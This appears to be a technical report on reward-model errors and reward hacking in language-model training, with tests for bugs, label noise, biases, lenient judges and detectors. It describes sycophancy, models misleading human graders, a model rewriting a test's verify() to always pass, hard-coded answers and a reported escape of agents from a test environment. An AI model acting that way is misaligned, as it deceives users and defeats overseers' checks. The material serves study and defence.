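High reward variance can also speed up learning of the wrong behavior. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the lowest RewardBench score (65.4, against 90.9 for the highest) had the most variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but not in true reward. How much accuracy matters also depends on the method. A perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

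Some reward errors slow training without changing the answer an ideal optimiser would eventually reach. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a bad answer whose proxy reward is above the policy's current average but below that of the best answer. Training can move the policy towards this answer first and stall there, so a run that stops early may end with a bad answer that an ideal optimiser would have avoided.

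The reward trained only on UltraFeedback answers would have looked best on a standard benchmark, at 76.2% accuracy, but it ranked Pythia's own answers correctly only 58.7% of the time. Razin and colleagues found that rewards with this combination trained models poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

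## Testing the reward for errors

A reward can score well on a benchmark and still rank the trained model's answers inaccurately, so tests of it have to include those answers. Answers from both the base and trained models to the held-out prompts used for the reward curves are usually enough. The right test depends on where the error comes from.

| Source of error | What goes wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
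| Bug in the code | The optimiser receives a different number from the intended reward | Send a few clearly good and clearly bad answers through the training code |
| Noisy or inconsistent labels | People choose carelessly, or by a different standard from the intended one | Have several people and an expert label the same pairs |
| Features that merely go with quality | The reward model gives credit for length, layout or a confident tone | Edit one feature of an answer and record the change in reward |
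| False passes | The judge accepts criteria that the answer doesn't meet | Have a stronger judge from another model family re-grade the same answers |
| Missing criteria | The reward ignores something that people care about | Grade the answers again without the rubric |

It makes sense to look for bugs first, because that takes minutes and a bug would invalidate all the other tests.

### Bugs

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue stories in a positive, happy tone. A change to their code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping only the reward tends to produce nonsense, but this bug also reversed the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent.

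The account is brief, but the algebra suggests what happened. Training normally maximises $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$. Reversing the whole expression gives $-r + \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$, which rewards the policy for moving away from the base model and soon leads to gibberish. If the KL term also changes sign on its own, its two reversals cancel out and training maximises $-r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$. The best policy is then

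$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{-r(x,y)/\beta},$$

so the worst-rated responses gain the most probability, while the penalty keeps them close to natural language.

The researchers told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, but the model quickly learned to write only such text, even when a story opened innocently. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggested giving every labeler a way to stop a run, like the cord that stops a Toyota assembly line.

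The telltale symptom of a flipped sign in the reward is fluent text of exactly the kind that labelers were told to rate lowest. Random errors in the reward would be very unlikely to produce this. The bug should also be visible in the logs if they record the reward model's raw score separately from the number that the optimiser receives. The raw score falls well below the base model's while the optimised number rises.

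A bug that affects only some answers is harder to notice. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without a line break between its 55th and 75th tokens. A mistake in a rule like this would penalise only some good summaries. A histogram of the rewards would show the mistake as a spike at a single value.

### Noisy and inconsistent labels

Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. To check the labels, the researchers compared several labelers' choices on the same questions, and two of the researchers also labeled 100 of those questions.

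| Agreement between | Story tone | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

On story tone, the labelers agreed with the researchers slightly more than with one another, as we would expect if they shared the researchers' standard but applied it less carefully. On summaries, they agreed more with one another than with the researchers, which suggests that they had their own standard. The margin of error is 2 points for agreement between labelers and 5 for agreement between researchers and labelers, so the pattern on summaries is only suggestive.

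Random labeling errors do less damage than errors that labelers share. If a labeler reverses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of choices at random, a response that should win with probability $p$ wins with probability $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores two points higher than another should win 88% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it wins about 73% of the time, and the reward model learns a lead of about one point. The scores move closer together but keep their order, given enough comparisons. Taking the majority of three labels also cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10%. Neither more labels nor a majority vote helps when the labelers share the wrong standard.

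Label noise also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. If 20% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model agrees with only 80% of them. A reward model's accuracy is therefore best compared with how often people agree with one another on the same pairs.

The next step is to measure the reward model's accuracy separately on pairs of answers from the base model and pairs from the trained model. Suppose it ranks 76% of 200 base pairs correctly, but only 60% of 200 trained pairs. The standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, so the 16-point fall is very unlikely to be chance. Part of it could still be due to the trained model's answers, which tend to resemble one another and so are harder to rank. If people's agreement with one another falls by a similar amount, the pairs have probably become harder; otherwise, the reward model is failing on the new answers.

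In a further set, each pair should contain one answer from the trained model and one from its base. These pairs show directly whether the trained model's higher reward reflects better answers.

### Features that go with quality

Reward models learn from examples in which good answers tend to share features besides quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred answers in preference datasets, so a reward model can use length as a stand-in for quality. The paper also lists other known biases, including biases toward agreement with the user, overconfidence, invented supporting details and redundant whitespace.

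Many of these features are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters, and counts line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that produce bold text. A correlation between such a count and the reward is a reason to look further, but doesn't prove a bias, since a longer answer may be better. To separate the two, we can edit the feature $f$ and nothing else, and average the change in reward over many answers:

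$$\Delta_f = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{edited}}) - r(x, y)\big].$$

Even a small change in the reward can matter after training. Suppose that adding a friendly closing line raises the reward by 0.2, and that 5% of the base model's answers have one. At $\beta = 0.05$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a closing line by $e^{0.2/0.05} \approx 55$. If the answers don't differ in any other way that affects the reward, 74% of the ideal policy's answers will end with such a line.

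Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran this test for length in *One Bias After Another*. They collected three answers to each question in a set of school mathematics questions: an incorrect answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a wordier version of the correct answer. The wordy answers averaged 477 words and the shorter correct ones 171. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or wordy.

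All five reward models showed a length bias, but not always in the same direction. An older model did no better than chance when the correct and incorrect answers had similar lengths, but it usually preferred a wordy correct answer to a concise incorrect one, seemingly only because the correct answer was longer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, penalised wordiness and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. A developer who assumes that reward models always favour long answers could add a length penalty and make the bias against wordiness worse.

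Removing all correlation between the reward and length is also the wrong goal. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two corrections that reduced the correlation but also lowered overall accuracy, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

Fein and colleagues also tested expressions of doubt. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included the expression of doubt. Training a policy on such a reward can teach it to sound certain whether or not it is right.

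An unwanted feature can dominate a whole training run. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy kept apologising because apologies raised its reward, and training collapsed. The paper illustrates this single case and gives no rates, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. The reward model may have learned the error from preference data in which polite refusals beat harmful answers, since refusals often begin with an apology. Comparing the scores of correct answers with and without an added apology would reveal the error before policy training.

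Ready-made tests exist for many of these features. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses JudgeBiasBench, which has separate sets of response pairs for length, appeals to authority, assertiveness, agreement with the user and other superficial qualities. *BiasReducer* also builds a set of pairs from real user votes in which people preferred the shorter or more plainly formatted response. Such pairs can expose a bias early, but the responses in them don't come from the developer's own policy.

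### Reading the highest-scoring answers

An edit test works only for features that somebody has thought of. Reading the answers that the reward favors can reveal others, and a language model can do much of the reading. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model examine 32 answers every five training steps, two for each of 16 prompts. Each answer came with its reward score and a label showing whether it had scored above the average for its prompt. The model looked for undesirable habits among the higher-scoring answers, and a habit counted only if it appeared for at least two prompts.

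They used this method to penalise the habits during training, and also trained a second policy on the reward model alone. In clinical counseling, the share of the second policy's replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost all of its stories eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Its scores on outside benchmarks fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 in counseling and from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8 in writing, while the reward kept rising.

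A person comparing two replies would have no reason to object to one that begins with "Okay", so overuse becomes visible only across many answers. A simple check is to list the openings, words and headings that appear much more often in the trained model's answers than in the base model's. An edit test can then show whether the reward model favors these features, because a policy can also pick up a habit by chance.

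### False passes by a judge

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate a judge's errors from errors in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once with a weak judge and once with a strong judge on each of two sets of prompts (12,519 medical and 19,806 science). The settings were otherwise the same. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded answers from the saved checkpoints against the same rubrics.

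Before training, they had each candidate judge grade the starting model's answers to 1,000 prompts per subject, and compared its verdicts with the panel's majority vote. The percentages are shares of all criteria:

| Judge | Agreement: medical | Agreement: science | False passes: medical | False passes: science | False fails: medical | False fails: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
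| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The weak judge was GPT-4o mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o mini's false-pass rate of 10.3% is high given that the starting model meets only a minority of the criteria. If the panel accepts 30% of them, GPT-4o mini, with a false-fail rate of 6.8%, accepts 30 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 33.5%, and about 31% of its passes are false. False passes are usually the more dangerous error in training because they reward the policy for something it hasn't done.

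To follow these errors during training, Mahmoud and colleagues defined the exploitation rate. It is the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, N_c(t)\, J_c(t)}{\sum_c w_c\, N_c(t)}.$$

The sums run over every criterion $c$ of every prompt, and $w_c$ is the criterion's weight. $N_c(t)$ is 1 if the training judge passes the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but failed it at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and 0 otherwise. $J_c(t)$ is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. If three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2 are newly passed and the panel unanimously rejects only the first, the rate is 50%.

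With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger models did not avoid the problem. In repeats of the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

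The 65% rate covers only new passes, so it doesn't mean that most of the model's total reward was false. Under the panel's stricter grading, the medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.246 at the start to 0.379 at step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450.

Some of the rise may also come from random variation. A criterion can fail at one checkpoint and pass at the next because the judge is inconsistent or the new answer happens to differ. As real improvement slows, these accidental passes make up a larger share of the new credit, so the rate can rise even if the policy exploits the judge no more than before. Random variation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the weak judge's total reward also kept rising while the panel's levelled off.

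GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence explanation for each of the 53,447 false passes across the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into groups. The examples in the table are invented. They use the criterion that an answer must tell the patient to stop a drug and see a doctor within two days.

| Type of failure | Share of false passes | Example of an answer that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|
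| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | It tells the patient to stop the drug but doesn't mention a doctor |
| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | It warns that the drug is dangerous, and the judge infers the rest |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | It gives general advice about drug safety |

The judges made these mistakes even though their instructions were to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. The weak judge made about seven times as many as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. This suggests that a developer can find a judge's main types of error before training starts by checking how it grades the base model's answers. Criteria with parts joined by "and" are a good place to start.

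The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels from medical experts and a similar number from scientists. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well, at 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

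On the starting model's answers, each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on at least 95% of criteria. This figure is only roughly comparable with the macro-F1 scores, because they are different measures and come from different answers. The comparison still suggests that the panel members share some errors, which adding another judge of the same kind would not reveal. People therefore need to grade at least a sample of the disputed criteria.

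### A stopping signal without a panel

Running three judges at every checkpoint may be too expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that uses only the policy's own probabilities, called the self-internalisation gap. It compares how the policy writes when it is given the rubric with how it writes when it is given only the question. If training teaches the policy to meet the rubric without being shown it, the two should become more alike.

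Let $C$ be the rubric for prompt $x$, and $\pi_t$ the policy at checkpoint $t$. The method samples ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view, and measures how much less likely each response would be without it:

$$\Delta^{(t)} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_t(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap is negative on average, and its size estimates the KL divergence per token between the two ways of answering. A rise towards zero means that the policy is learning to answer as if it had seen the rubric.

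The comparison is useful only if the answers written with the rubric are good, and they were. Even before training, the panel gave the medical model's answers 0.75 when the model had the rubric. Without the rubric, the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38. The score with the rubric stayed high throughout training, so the closing of the gap wasn't due to those answers getting worse.

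In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best across the three model sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the training reward's peak.

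But the gap can't measure anything that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the final checkpoint, yet when the judges graded without the rubric, they preferred the base model's answers to that checkpoint's.

### Criteria that nobody wrote down

The medical model trained with the strong judge is the one that won on 85.8% of 500 prompts with the rubric and lost on 78.4% without it. The rubric-free judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities, seeing each pair in both orders:

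| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a safety warning or a style of presentation. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or other undesirable content. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

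During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more inclusion criteria tended to give longer answers with more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims. The model seems to have made more mistakes largely because it made more claims.

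These are correlations, and the experiment didn't test whether a more balanced rubric would have prevented the loss. The rubric-free judges also weren't entirely neutral, because they had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Most patients would probably agree with that standard, but different instructions could have produced a smaller preference for the base model. All of the judges were language models, and each set-up had only one training run, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the change.

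Using the strong judge still made the drop in the overall rating much smaller. In medicine, the rating fell by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and 1.0 with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 points with the weak judge and 0.3 with the strong one.

People can also reward the wrong thing because an instruction is missing. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that the researchers had only asked labelers to ensure accuracy, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues add that copying is easy to check for, so labelers who mainly looked for copying could work quickly.

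A trivial baseline exposed the problem, which testing the reward model against more of the labelers' choices would have missed because the model had learned their preferences well. Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human summary 97% of the time for Reddit and 89% for news. If a method that involves no summarising beats careful human work, the grading standard probably leaves out something that matters in a summary.

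A developer can also look for missing criteria before training by trying to cheat the rubric. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write an answer designed to earn full marks despite a serious defect. The attack succeeds if the usual judge passes the answer on every criterion and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

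Yang and colleagues revised their rubrics after each successful attack, for up to seven rounds. Averaged over nine test sets, the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question. A version that wrote test answers without trying to exploit the rubric reached only 72.8%, so deliberately looking for loopholes seems to matter. However, the same language model wrote the rubrics, attacks and repairs, so it may have missed the same problems in each role. After a failed training run, the policy's own highest-scoring answers can serve as additional attacks, since they come from thousands of attempts to score well.

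## Finding what the model has learned to exploit

Tests of the reward show which of its errors a policy could exploit. Explaining a particular drop in quality also requires examining the policy's answers to see which errors it did exploit.

### How a rare answer becomes a habit

A policy can learn to exploit a flaw in the judge without any representation of that flaw. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that the judge overrates. That answer scores higher than the others, so training makes the phrase slightly more likely. The phrase then appears slightly more often in the next batch, and training reinforces it again. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* explains that reinforcing a hack makes that specific sequence of actions more likely.

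In a rough model, each training step multiplies the odds of the phrase appearing in an answer by 1.05. If the phrase starts in 0.1% of answers, it reaches 1% after 47 steps, 10% after 97, 50% after 142 and 90% after 187. If it adds 0.5 to an answer's reward, it contributes 0.005 to the average reward at step 47, 0.05 at step 97 and 0.45 at step 187. The odds grow at the same rate throughout, but on a plot of the average reward the change seems to begin at around step 100.

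GRPO can reinforce a rare exploit especially strongly. In its usual form, it subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of 16 answers to a prompt uses the exploit and scores higher than the other 15, which all tie, its adjusted score is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$, whether it led by half a point or a hundredth. Once half of the answers use the exploit, each of those gets only 1.0. These figures assume exact ties, which are common with a pass-or-fail test or a short rubric but unusual with a reward model's scores.

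### Searching for the exploit

The search starts with the base and trained models' answers to the same few hundred prompts, all scored with both the proxy reward $r$ and the gold score $g$. For each prompt $i$, the disagreement is

$$D_i = \big(r_i^{\text{trained}} - r_i^{\text{base}}\big) - \big(g_i^{\text{trained}} - g_i^{\text{base}}\big).$$

The average of $D_i$ is the change in the proxy gap, so ranking the prompts by $D_i$ shows where that change comes from. If the two scores have different units, the same method works with each change replaced by its rank among the prompts. Four invented cases show how to read the results:

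| Change in proxy reward | Change in gold score | Disagreement | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.40 | −0.20 | 0.60 | A possible exploit |
| +0.05 | −0.30 | 0.35 | A loss that the reward doesn't measure |
| +0.50 | +0.45 | 0.05 | A real improvement |
| −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.05 | A loss that the reward did not encourage |

The next step is to read the 30 to 50 cases with the most disagreement, describe in a few words what changed in each, and group similar descriptions. Some of these cases will be at the top only because a grader made a mistake, so it helps to grade them all again. It also helps to compare them with a random sample of the trained model's other answers. If 60% of the top cases and 58% of the random ones begin with the same phrase, the phrase doesn't explain why the top cases are worse. Invented references in 40% of the top cases and 5% of the random ones would be a much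 better lead.

The best way to confirm a suspected exploit is to stop rewarding it. An edit test on finished answers shows whether the feature raises the reward. To find out whether that reward caused the habit, the developer can retrain from the base model with one change, such as deleting the feature from every answer before the judge grades it. If the habit no longer develops and the gold score no longer falls, the exploit probably caused the drop. If the habit disappears but the gold score still falls, another exploit is lowering it.

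Removing the extra reward for a habit and continuing to train the finished model is less informative, because the habit may persist if training doesn't penalize it.

### Human approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

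The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary reward but 3 points higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 20% and the primary reward has the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower overall (−0.8 + 0.6). If the ratings have a weight of 30%, it scores 0.2 points higher (−0.7 + 0.9). With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of choosing the flattering answer over the frank one would be about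 one-seventh of the base model's in the first case and about seven times the base model's in the second.

OpenAI had some warning before the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", although their instructions covered tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI's offline evaluations found no problem, and users responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* notes that OpenAI had no targeted test for excessive friendliness. The company decided to launch because of the positive results.

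The A/B tests were a poor check on this change because they too measured what users liked in the short term. An independent score would have had to measure something else, such as whether the model corrects a user who is wrong.

Withdrawing the update gave good evidence that the update caused the sycophancy, but not that the ratings alone did, because it removed the new reward and every other change at once. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, and The Decoder adds that ChatGPT's memory feature made the effect stronger.

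Human approval can also be misleading when people are trying to judge correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were right, then compared their verdicts with the known answers. Training on human feedback made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. The trained models learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and to write faulty programs that were harder to check.

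The search procedure would rank these cases at the top only if the gold score came from the known answers, because a second group of equally hurried people would probably accept the same mistakes.

### AI judges with a planted bias

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, so it can be hard to tell which of them a policy exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting a single known bias in each training run. One judge graded the answer against a rubric, and a second looked only for a particular feature. The reward was

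$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b,$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the first judge's score, $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, explicit self-praise and a set output format. The researchers tried each one on instruction-following prompts and on health prompts, which made eight runs. In every run, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, and Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges.

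The average gap between the full reward and the clean one is $\alpha$ times the share of answers with the feature. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, a gap of 0.2 means that 40% of answers have it. Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step at which both this gap and the share of high-scoring answers that used the feature had passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the step that came up most often.

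Six of the eight runs developed hacking. The two that did not were the runs with blessing phrases in instruction following and the set format in health, perhaps because the model rarely produced those features there. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of the feature appearing in successful answers divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. For example, if 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones have a feature, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11 and the ratio is 2.25.

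| Prompts | Feature | Odds ratio | Hacking begins (step) | Best detector's estimate (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions | Set format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |

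For both sets of prompts, hacking began earlier for features with higher odds ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often occurs in good answers, training reinforces it along with whatever made those answers good. With three runs in each set, chance alone would produce this order in both sets one time in 36. The features may also have differed in how common they were at the start, which would affect when hacking began.

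How fast a hack spreads seems to depend on how easily the model can produce it. In five of the six runs, use of the feature grew by at least 40% in the 100 steps after hacking began. The exception was the set format, which Qwen3-4B produced correctly only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how quickly the format spread.

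Wang and colleagues also trained a model on each set of prompts without the bonus. These control runs show what happens when the exploit has no payoff:

| Model | Instruction following (IFBench) | Health (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a set format | 27.3 | No hacking |
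| Bonus for blessing phrases | No hacking | 43.2 |

All three hacked instruction-following models scored below their base, but only one of the three health models did. In the other two, hacking cancelled much of the improvement. The gaps of about 10 points between the self-praising models and their controls are large, but estimating their margin of error would require repeated runs.

A general benchmark could have hidden the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising instruction-following model scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for its base and 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's grader rewards some of the same features.

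They also built a detection agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards in the training logs but has no access to the clean reward or the bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut, counts how often it occurs, and narrows down when it began. The better of two versions missed the reference dates by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. Most of that error came from the set format, which spread so slowly that the thresholds gave dates between steps 301 and 443.

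Monitors that examined the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six hacks. A habit like self-praise is hard to spot in a single answer, as it was with the counseling replies that began with "Okay". Each of the six runs contained exactly one planted hack, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how well it would tell several biases apart.

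### Code and tests

A program can pass its tests without solving the task. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) includes an example based on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the test file. With the numbers 2, 5 and 7 and a target of 37, an honest solution is 5 × 7 + 2. The hack is to replace the checking function, `verify()`, with one that always reports a pass, so any solution earns full marks.

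The developer can easily confirm this exploit by keeping a copy of the original test where the model can't edit it and running both versions on the same solution. If the edited test passes and the original fails, the model was rewarded for an incorrect solution. Training with only the protected copy removes the reward for editing the test.

Protecting the test file doesn't stop every such exploit. In another of Quan and colleagues' examples, a program that should group documents instead contains the expected group numbers for the known test documents. The test is intact, so only new documents would expose the problem. In a third example, an agent playing the word game Wordle reads the answer from a file and then makes up a plausible series of guesses. Its answer is correct, and only a record of its actions shows that it came from the file.

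In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes cheating easier to measure by planting exploits in real-world terminal and coding tasks. Software can detect whether an agent has used one, without a person or a judge interpreting what it did. The same idea would work in a developer's own training environment, although a planted exploit can't show how often the model finds other exploits.

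### How well detectors work

When nobody has planted the exploit, researchers often ask another language model whether an answer looks like a hack. Quan and colleagues tested six models as detectors. Their benchmark combines 92,761 examples from eleven public datasets, and the main test used 5,021 of them. For each example, each detector read the prompt and the response, including any tool use, and gave a probability that the response was a hack.

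They summarise the results with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean response, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three hacks score 90, 60 and 40 and three clean responses score 50, 20 and 10, the hack has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89. The curve plots the share of hacks caught against the share of clean responses wrongly flagged as the suspicion threshold changes.

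| Detector | AUROC, all examples pooled | AUROC, average over datasets | Clean responses flagged at a threshold of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (one dataset missing) | 0.960 | 0.938 | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 35.3% |

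The pooled figure can overstate how well a detector works, because it also counts ranking an obvious hack from one dataset above an obviously clean response from another. It can understate it if the detector's scores run higher in some datasets than in others but rank the responses well within each one, which may be why GPT-5 Nano does better on the per-dataset average.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 3.5% of clean responses. If 100 of 10,000 responses are hacks, it flags 90 of them along with about 347 clean ones, so only about one alarm in five is correct. The detector is still useful for finding hacks, because reading 437 responses is much easier than reading 10,000.

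The detectors were weakest where agents take many steps. Among the models with results for every dataset, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on the two datasets of multi-turn tool use than on the others, and the share of hacks they caught was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. These datasets also differ from the others in length, tasks and types of hack, so tool use may not be the whole reason. Quan and colleagues left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, so the results don't cover the longest agent runs.

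The same four models were right on at least 98% of the examples involving reward tampering, the category that includes the rewritten `verify()` function. On changes to the surrounding environment, such as altering a timeout, their accuracy was only 54% to 72%, though there were at most 43 examples. A developer should therefore check that a detector works on examples of the kind of exploit they expect to find.

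The transcript's format also affects AUROC. Removing the written reasoning raised it from 0.779 to 0.849 for one small model but lowered it from 0.977 to 0.950 for a stronger model.

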